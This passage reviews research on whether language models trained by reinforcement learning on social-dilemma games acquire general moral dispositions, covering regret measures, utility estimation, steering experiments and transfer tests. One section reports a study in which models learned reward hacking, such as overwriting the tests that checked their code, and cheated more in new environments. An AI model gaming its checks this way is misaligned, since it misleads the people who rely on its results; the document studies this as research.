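Tennant and colleagues tried their models on four other games, with new labels and an otherwise identical prompt. Two were the stag hunt and chicken. In the third, Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the fourth, Iterated Defective Coordination, both players do best by choosing the move labelled "defect".

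The researchers measured performance by moral regret:

moral regret = highest moral reward available in the game − moral reward the model obtained

In Defective Coordination, the utilitarian reward is 8 for mutual defection, 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise. Against a random opponent, a model that always cooperates gets 2 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1, so its utilitarian regret is 8 − 1 = 7 points a round. A model that always defects averages 4, so its regret is 8 − 4 = 4. No policy can do better, because a random opponent's moves can't be predicted. Only 3 of the cooperator's 7 points of regret are therefore due to its choices.

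The next table shows the same calculation for all five games, using the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues. The last two columns give the regret as a percentage of the highest joint payoff, so that the games can be compared.

| Game | Highest joint payoff | Average joint payoff if the model always cooperates | Regret, always cooperates | Regret, always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 10% | 50% |
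| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 17% | 50% |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 88% | 50% |

The utilitarian models had lower regret in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and higher regret in the three coordination games, with the highest in Defective Coordination. The table shows the same order for a model that always cooperates, and the utilitarian models' moves confirm that they essentially always cooperated, regardless of the payoffs or the opponent's previous move.

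Defective Coordination is the only one of the five games in which a utilitarian does better by always defecting against a random opponent, so it is the clearest test of whether the models had learned to maximise the joint total. The models failed it. A utilitarian that expected its opponent to repeat its last move might reasonably cooperate after the opponent cooperated. But after the opponent defected, it should expect 8 points from defecting and 0 from cooperating, and the models still cooperated.

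Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have acquired a general bias towards cooperation, because cooperation was always the best choice in the training game, or it may be unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. In either case, it did not learn the goal its reward encoded. It never had to compare totals in the prisoner's dilemma, because the label "action1" always led to the higher total.

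On the deontological measure, the utilitarian models did about as well as the models trained on the rule. A model that always cooperates has no deontological regret in any game, because it never defects. Low regret on a rule can therefore come from a policy unrelated to the rule, so a researcher also needs to see how the model moves after its opponent defects.

The deontological models had very little regret in any of the games. Tennant and colleagues treat this as generalisation, and a model that follows the deontological rule can indeed ignore the payoffs, because the rule depends only on the opponent's last move. But every model they trained, including the selfish ones, played in much the same way in all five games. In Bach or Stravinsky, a selfish player that regards its opponent as random should choose "cooperate", which earns 1.5 points on average, compared with 1 for "defect". A habit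 carried over from the training game explains this uniformity better than a goal does. Models trained against another learning model showed similar patterns with slightly more noise.

### Estimating a utility function from choices

Economists have a more systematic method. They record a player's choices in many games and calculate which preferences would best explain them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, applies this method to GPT-4o and to the two versions of it that the researchers had fine-tuned on calculated best moves. It uses the following utility function:

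utility = (1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · own payoff if the other player acted the same way − e · shortfall − g · lead

All the amounts are expected values, calculated from the model's stated beliefs about the other player. The shortfall is how many points the model ends up behind the other player, and the lead is how many points it ends up ahead. The weight e measures envy, g measures guilt, and κ is the moral weight of *homo moralis*. The probability of each strategy is proportional to exp(utility / s), where a larger s means noisier choices. The researchers then find the values that make the observed choices most likely.

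Each model played 18 games 50 times. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The others were trust games, in which one player can invest and the other can return a share, and ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division that the other can reject. The table gives the estimates, with the values used to generate the training data in brackets. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same games.

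| Parameter | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy, e | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| Guilt, g | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| Moral weight, κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |
| Noise, s | 7.19 | 1.77 | 4.53 | 2.41 |

These results are a useful test of the method because the intended values are known. The moral version came close to its intended moral weight but kept most of GPT-4o's apparent guilt. The selfish version lost much of the guilt, but its moral weight rose from 0.05 to 0.17, when training should have lowered it. The researchers suggest that the data may provide little information about κ when a model expects others to act much as it does, because the first two terms of the formula are then almost equal. The 400 training examples may also have been too few. We cannot tell from the estimates alone whether the training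 or the measurement went wrong.

A model's stated beliefs provide a separate check, because its moves should be consistent with them. In one prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 90 points and a lone cooperator 10, while mutual cooperation gave each player 45 and mutual defection 15. The selfish version put the probability that the second player would cooperate at 50 per cent after cooperation and 47 per cent after defection. Given these beliefs, opening with cooperation would earn it 27.5 points on average, and opening with defection about 50. Yet it cooperated every time it moved first, in this game and in the five others. When it moved second, it always defected, as a selfish player should.

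The researchers think the training data caused this mistake. To distinguish the selfish player from other types, they had included many games in which cooperating first was the selfish choice, and the model may have learned the common answer instead of the calculation.

The moral version responded to payoffs in a way that the utilitarian models of Tennant and colleagues did not. In five of the six prisoner's dilemmas, it always cooperated after cooperation. In the game just described, it did so only 32 per cent of the time, a difference that a fixed habit of cooperating would not have produced. That game is the only one of the six in which a defector and a cooperator together earn more than two cooperators (100 points compared with 90), so universal cooperation is not the best rule for everyone to follow.

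The estimates are presented as a compact summary of behaviour, without a claim that they are the model's real preferences. This caution is necessary because GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs were, and the formula still produced a precise estimate of its guilt.

### Applying the method to models trained by reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have estimated such a utility function for a language model trained with PPO on social dilemmas, but the method would need only a few changes. The most important is to account for the reference model, because an estimate that leaves it out would count old habits as new preferences. For two moves, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be rearranged to give

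log[ p(D) / p(C) ] − log[ p_ref(D) / p_ref(C) ] = [ R(D) − R(C) ] / β

Here D and C are defecting and cooperating, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of defection from 0.10 to about 0.94. The left side is then about 5, which equals the 1-point gain divided by a β of 0.2. In a new game, the same calculation gives the reward difference implied by the model's behaviour. Researchers could then check whether this difference changes with the payoffs as it would under the intended reward. If β changed during training or the model never reached the optimum, the scale of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is still informative.

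The test games also need to vary enough to separate similar dispositions. Suppose a player gives its own points a weight of 1 and the other player's points a weight of w, where w is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a utilitarian. In the prisoner's dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, cooperating lowers the player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3, so any player with w above one third cooperates. Cooperation in this game alone therefore cannot distinguish a utilitarian from a player with a w of 0.4.

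If the number of points a player gives up to cooperate rises to 2, only players with w above two thirds cooperate. If it rises to 4, a utilitarian should stop cooperating, because each cooperative move lowers the joint total by 1 point. A model that follows the deontological rule should still cooperate with a cooperator. A few such games would narrow down w and distinguish the utilitarian disposition from the deontological one. Unlike Defective Coordination, they would keep the structure of the training game, in which each player decides whether to give up points for the other.

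It is harder to elicit beliefs about the other player's move from a model that has learned to answer with only its own move. The prompt could instead state what the other player will do, so researchers wouldn't need to ask for those beliefs. With an open model, researchers can also read the probabilities of the two labels directly instead of sampling each answer 50 times.

### Evidence from inside the model

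Tests of behaviour can cover only the situations researchers think of. Examining a model's internal calculations might show whether its moves depend on something like concern for the other player or only on a label. As a model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these numbers into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes.

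Chojnacki steered three small open models in a prisoner's dilemma where "green" meant cooperating and "blue" meant defecting. Llama-3-8B's average probability of defection was about 70 per cent without steering, 75 per cent with negative steering on a feature related to good and bad faith, and 47 per cent with positive steering. In Gemma-2B, a feature for sacrifice changed the probability from 69 to 22 per cent. A feature for trust barely changed it, though one might expect trust to matter most.

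Chojnacki tried 2,339 features in Gemma-2B alone, and with that many, some will have large effects by chance or for unrelated reasons. Features for the words "green" and "blue" also had strong effects. This confirms that the method works, but also shows that steering can change a model's moves without affecting anything like a moral disposition.

To find the cause of cooperation in Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured which move the model favoured after each of its 32 layers. It favoured defection for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 per cent, before falling to 39 per cent in the last layer. They also found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled the choice. Varying the value along this direction at one layer changed the probability of cooperation from 0 to about 93 per cent.

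Two further results count against reading this as a switch for cooperativeness. The late swing towards cooperation disappeared when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", so it depended on the words. In the stag hunt, pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it choose the safe option more often instead of the joint hunt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reasonably cite this as evidence that the direction is more than a code for the word "Defect", but a disposition to cooperate should have had the opposite effect.

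When the researchers repeated their search with new prompts, they consistently found a different direction from the original, and setting its value had almost no effect on the choice. Random directions produced only erratic changes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, provide a better template for such a check. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, and compared Llama-3.1-8B's features under a prompt that called it generous and one that called it selfish. They then ran the model with the generous prompt but set one group of features to their values under the selfish prompt. This lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equally large group chosen at random from the remaining candidate features lowered it by only 0.6 points.

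The steering also carried over to other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16 per cent of its money without steering, 43 per cent with generous steering and 3 per cent with selfish steering. Steering barely changed the model's numerical answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply raise or lower every number. But the features came from prompts with the words "generous" and "selfish", so they may partly reflect how the model acts out a described character.

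None of these three studies trained its models on social dilemmas, so they show what can influence a model's moves but not what PPO changes. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a model during reinforcement learning in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using GRPO and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They found that behaviour the reward encouraged had spread to similar actions that earned nothing. However, their features came from a separate model that read the transcripts, so these features describe what the trained model wrote, not how it chose its moves. Many of the resulting explanations seemed plausible to human readers, but only some helped them in practical tasks.

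If a model was trained with PPO using a LoRA adapter, researchers could more easily compare it with the original by running the same prompt with the adapter on and off. They could then find the features that differ and restore their adapter-off values one group at a time. If a selfish model stopped defecting only when they restored features related to labels, it probably had no general selfish disposition. They could also test whether a utilitarian model uses the other player's payoffs by replacing its internal representation of those payoffs with one from a different game. This test would only make sense if the model's moves respond to payoffs, which a behavioural test would first have to show for the utilitarian models of Tennant and colleagues.

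### Controls for a convincing check

Even a model that passes all these tests might have passed them before training. The untrained model of Tennant and colleagues offered little to compare, because it seldom produced a legal move. Four comparisons would be more informative:

- **The untrained model, scored by label probabilities.** Researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the two labels even if it would have answered with something else. They should also report how small those probabilities are.
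- **A model trained only to give legal answers.** It receives −6 for illegal output and 0 for either move. It shows how the model plays once it has learned the format.
- **A model trained on random rewards.** Each legal move earns a random number of points, so neither move is better on average. Any change beyond the previous model's comes from the training process itself, for instance because a few lucky rewards in small batches made one move more common.
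- **A model rewarded for one fixed answer.** It earns the same points for cooperating whatever the payoffs are, like the kindness reward in the earlier work of Tennant and colleagues. If a utilitarian model plays exactly as this one does in every test, the results give no evidence that it learned to maximise welfare.

Researchers should publish the results for each random seed, because an average can hide models that learned opposite habits.

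Varying the labels and the order of the table during training would also help. If each label stood for cooperating in half of the prompts, and the cooperative row came first in half of them, a model could not earn a high reward by always choosing the same label or position. Varying the payoffs so that the utilitarian reward sometimes favours defection would force a model to compare total payoffs. Researchers should keep some games, labels and table layouts out of training for use in the tests, and write down in advance which move each possible disposition would produce in those tests.

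## Does the disposition carry over to tasks that are not games?

Training on social dilemmas can change a model's answers well outside the games, but the change does not always match the value the reward was meant to teach. In recent studies, training a model to maximise its own points made it more selfish when dividing money, and moral rewards led models to take fewer harmful actions in some settings. But a moral reward lowered a large model's score on a test of moral judgement.

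### Prompts without payoffs

Tennant and colleagues gave their trained models three short prompts without a payoff table. The first only asked for a choice between "action3" and "action4", the second added that the model was playing a game with another agent, and the third also gave that agent's last move. These labels were new but had the same form as the training labels. Nothing in the prompts made either action kinder, so the models had no moral choice to make.

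Several models mostly answered the bare prompt with something other than one of the two labels, but when the prompt mentioned a game, most models chose a label more than 80 per cent of the time. The deontological models tended to choose "action3", the lower-numbered label, as they had learned to choose "action1" in training. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the learned values may carry over to any prompt that resembles a game, but acknowledge that the models may only have learned to pick the lower number.

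When the prompt included the other agent's last move, the models trained on the deontological or utilitarian reward returned cooperation more often than chance. This doesn't show that the disposition carries over, because a fixed answer would produce the same result. If the other agent's last move is "action3" half the time, a model that always answers "action3" returns cooperation in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 25 per cent for a model that chooses at random.

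Similarly, a model that always answers "action4" appears both to retaliate and to exploit cooperators more often than chance. The selfish models showed the same pattern, which Tennant and colleagues take as a sign that selfishness learned in one setting can appear in another. To support that reading, they would need to show that the models' answers depended on the other agent's last move.

The prompt about two flatmates is a better test because its actions have a moral meaning. "action3" is cleaning the flat and "action4" is waiting for the flatmate to do it. The models' choices were closer to random, but the selfish models still leaned towards waiting and the deontological and utilitarian ones towards cleaning. The untrained model also gave legal answers more readily than it did to the payoff table, so the trained models can be compared with it. However, the helpful action again had the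 lower number. Swapping the two labels would show whether the models were responding to the story or to the numbers.

### Selfish training and selfish answers

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), trained a model to maximise its payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. It learned to defect. They then compared it with the model before training on three tests:

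- **The dictator game:** the model decides how much of a sum to give away.
- **Social value orientation:** a psychological measure based on choices between different ways of dividing money between oneself and someone else.
- **The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire:** a questionnaire about feelings of superiority and hostility towards rivals.

The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic.

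The choice of opponent may have helped selfishness carry over to other tasks. If the opponent cooperated whatever the model did, defecting always earned the model more points, even over the whole game, and always hurt a player who was helping it. That would teach selfishness more clearly than playing against tit for tat, where defecting loses points for a player who values future rewards.

The dictator game and the social value measure still involve choosing between amounts, so a model that had learned to pick whatever gives it the largest number would look more selfish on both. That habit would be fairly general, and possibly harmful in an agent that handles money, but it would not necessarily affect how the model treats people in tasks that don't involve amounts.

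The questionnaire has no payoffs, so this habit can't explain a change in its scores. But it measures how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts. If agreeing with a statement always counts towards narcissism, a model that has become more inclined to agree with anything will also score higher. Adding statements about modesty would reveal this tendency.

Comparing a model only with its version from before training also doesn't show whether the selfish reward caused the change. Liu and colleagues found that even rewards unrelated to games can change how much a model cooperates. Training a second copy with random rewards would show how much of the new selfishness comes from the selfish reward.

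### Public goods games and harmful actions

Moral training on games can also reduce harmful behaviour elsewhere. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) used explicit moral rewards to train a model on games described only in numbers, with no moral language. The model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. A habit of choosing a particular label would probably not cause this reduction.

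The reduction appeared only after training on iterated public goods games, not after training on pairwise games based on reciprocity. One possible reason is that reciprocity works badly in a group. In the seven-player public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to every player. The contributor loses 0.77 tokens, and the other six gain 1.37 between them. A player who withholds a contribution to punish one free-rider therefore also hurts the five others.

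A moral reward in a pairwise game can teach a model to respond to the opponent's last move, which has no equivalent in most everyday tasks. In a public goods game, a moral reward may instead teach the model to give something up for other people's benefit. The model also chooses an amount in these games rather than one of two labels, which makes it harder to earn a high reward by memorising a single answer.

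The training helped only when the environment's complexity matched the model's ability. This is probably because a model learns little from PPO or GRPO when nearly all its moves earn the same reward, as happens when a game is far too easy or far too hard for it.

The 35 per cent figure is the largest reduction, so the typical effect was smaller. If it is a relative reduction, a model that had acted harmfully in 20 per cent of cases would still do so in 13 per cent. Trying several games and models also makes it more likely that the best result is partly due to chance. The claim would be stronger if another team chose the successful combination of game and model in advance and found the same effect in new environments.

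### A moral reward that lowered a moral test score

Singh tested larger models after training them on the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. One reward was the payoff alone, and the others added either a moral reward for the move or a judge's score for the reasoning behind it.

Singh used two tests that were not games. The first had 200 questions from ETHICS, a collection of short moral cases with agreed answers. Half were about whether an action was wrong, and half were about whether a claim about duty was reasonable. The second had 30 stories about dilemmas such as corruption or whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. Singh rated every action for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness. The story score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is more ethical.

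| Reward | ETHICS, Gemma 27B | ETHICS, Gemma 9B | ETHICS, Llama 8B | Stories, Gemma 27B | Stories, Gemma 9B | Stories, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% | 81.0% | 62.5% | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Payoff only | 77.5% | 81.0% | 63.5% | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Payoff and moral reward for the move | 66.5% | 83.0% | 63.0% | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Payoff and score for the reasoning | 66.5% | 83.5% | 62.5% | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

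With either moral reward, the 27-billion-parameter model answered 23 fewer ETHICS questions correctly, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. In a later experiment with five seeds, accuracy fell to about 67 or 68 per cent with the moral rewards but stayed at 78 per cent with random rewards, so reinforcement learning in general did not cause the drop. Formatting problems did not cause it either, because almost all of the model's answers were still readable.

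Lower accuracy may mean that the model became too strict rather than less moral. Suppose 100 of the 200 cases are acceptable and 100 are not, and the model at first judges 78 of each correctly. If it then recognises 83 of the unacceptable cases but only 50 of the acceptable ones, its accuracy falls from 78 to 66.5 per cent. Counting errors on acceptable and unacceptable cases separately would show whether this happened.

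The same model chose slightly more ethical actions in the stories after moral training, which gives some support to the idea that the disposition carries over. In the later experiment, which used 205 stories, its score improved from 0.060 to 0.041 with the moral reward for moves and to 0.045 with the reward for reasoning. With random rewards, it stayed between 0.058 and 0.062. Moral rewards, unlike random ones, also made the model's choices more stable under contrary role instructions. A quarter of the training games had included such instructions.

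Singh writes that the reward for reasoning gave the lowest story scores across models, but the table shows this only for the largest model. The 9-billion-parameter model chose less ethical actions after every kind of training, and Llama improved even with the selfish reward. These differences are small for a test of 30 stories. The ratings also come from a single research group, and Singh did not check whether other people agreed with them.

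It is also puzzling that the two moral rewards had the same effect on ETHICS. The judge scored every answer, but the moral reward for moves rarely applied because the 27-billion-parameter model already cooperated so often. Apart from those rare cases, training with the reward for moves was the same as training on the payoff alone, which barely changed the model's accuracy.

Either a few rewards can shift a large model's moral judgements, or the runs differed in some other way. Singh acknowledges that an equally rare reward with no moral content might have had some of these effects, but did not test one.

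### Do the tests resemble the training too closely?

An and Du object that the results of Tennant and colleagues can't establish generalisation because the test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. The failures with swapped labels and reordered tables support this objection.

The 2026 studies largely resolve the concern that the test tasks resemble the training games. ETHICS questions and stories about whistleblowing look nothing like payoff tables, and *Pedagogical Games* used environments with unrelated content. These results make it hard to argue that game training affects only behaviour in games. But they do not establish that the model carried over the value its training rewarded, since Singh's largest model improved on one moral test and got worse on another.

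Researchers can show that a particular value has carried over only if models trained on different moral rewards give different answers in new situations. They could ask the models about cases where breaking a promise would benefit more people than keeping it. A model trained on the utilitarian reward should favour breaking the promise more often than one trained on the deontological reward. If both models only became more helpful or more cautious, the training would have changed them without teaching them either theory.

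An and Du's own experiment comes closer to such a test, since they trained models on written dilemmas to follow one moral theory and tested them on new dilemmas. Their alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarian training and 0.450 for deontological training. The score for a theory f is

score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / [ sum of exp(s / τ) over all three theories ]

Here s is the share of the model's choices that fit a theory, and τ determines how much the formula magnifies differences in s between theories. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's choices fit utilitarianism and 55 per cent fit each of the other two theories. Its utilitarian score is 0.45 if τ is 0.1 but 0.99 if τ is 0.01. A small change in behaviour can therefore cause a large rise in the score.

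The order of the options could also matter. The first option fits the deontological answer in 74.7 per cent of the test dilemmas. If the prompts kept this order, a model could appear fairly deontological by always choosing the first option.

A milder form of An and Du's objection applies to their own work, because the new dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same two-option format. Unless option order explains the result, the test does show that the models could do more than repeat memorised answers to particular dilemmas.

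### When training stays narrow

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's behaviour on tasks like those in training while hardly changing it elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with flawed scoring. The models learned reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting such flaws instead of doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests that checked their code.

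The models also cheated more in new environments, especially in coding tasks and where it was obvious how to raise the score. But their answers to questions about their goals and character barely changed. In tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, they behaved much as they had before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried telling a model during training that cheating was terrible and that it must never cheat. They thought that rewarding the model for disobeying might make it misbehave more generally. The model learned to cheat anyway, with almost no effect on the tests of broader misbehaviour.

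The researchers conclude that the models learned some useful tricks and perhaps a slight tendency to use them, but no general disposition. A model trained on the prisoner's dilemma could likewise learn a trick, such as taking the largest amount on offer, without becoming more selfish in other ways.

However, the same two models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, so they were capable of a broad change. In some earlier experiments, training on reward hacking also led to much wider misbehaviour. The researchers had first trained those models on documents describing the cheats, which may have led the models to associate cheating with a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov add that their own training may have been too weak or too focused on software.

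*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), by contrast, reports that models learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being instructed to, and that the resulting strategies were "not always narrow". Dispositions learned through reinforcement learning seem to carry over to other tasks in some cases but not in others.

### What could explain the difference?

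The choice of opponent may explain why payoff training made Jiao and colleagues' model more selfish but hardly changed Singh's largest model. Singh used tit for tat, against which cooperation yields a higher payoff over several rounds, and his model already cooperated almost every time before training. If it kept cooperating under the payoff reward, it never learned the selfish behaviour that might have carried over to other tasks. Its cooperation rate after payoff training would help to test this explanation.

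The type of game clearly mattered in *Pedagogical Games*, but it can't account for all the results. Jiao and colleagues found broad changes after training on a pairwise game, and so did Singh with moral rewards. These experiments used different rewards and tests, and Singh's training also included text unrelated to payoffs. Perhaps pairwise games can change a model's choices about money or its moral judgements, but not how often it takes harmful actions in an interactive task.

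Model size has no simple effect either. Moral rewards lowered the ETHICS score of Singh's largest model but slightly raised the score of the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. Yudelson and Ivanov found little carry-over in models much larger than either. *Pedagogical Games* suggests that how well the difficulty of the training matches the model's ability may matter more than size.

Another problem is that almost any training can improve a small model's test scores. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen models on different tasks and then tested their reasoning about social situations. The table shows the scores in per cent.

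| Training | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 75.4 |
| Matrix games | 64.1 | 76.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64.1 | 76.4 |
| Mathematics | 65.9 | 75.9 |

Training the small model on tic-tac-toe or mathematics (the last two rows) helped as much as training it on matrix games, so it probably learned something general, such as how to answer in the required format. Without those two rows, its improvement would look like strong evidence that matrix games teach social understanding. The larger model gained less than a point from matrix games. The test measures skill, not willingness to help, but studies of moral training also need to compare against training on unrelated tasks.

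The result also depends on how closely the test resembles the training. Dividing money is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma than answering questions about character, and Yudelson and Ivanov likewise saw more change in tasks that resembled their training. Researchers could find where an effect stops by testing models on tasks that are less and less like the training game. The moral dilemmas in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* would be a useful middle step because they keep the payoffs of a social dilemma but make the profitable move unethical. Later tasks could remove the payoffs, and finally the other player.

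Training could also use realistic scenarios instead of games. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on such scenarios, with rewards for beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training did not cover. Rewards in games are exact and easy to compute, but it is unclear how much transfer is lost by training on games. To measure this, researchers could train one copy of a model on games and another on realistic scenarios, with the same amount of computation, and give both copies the same tests.
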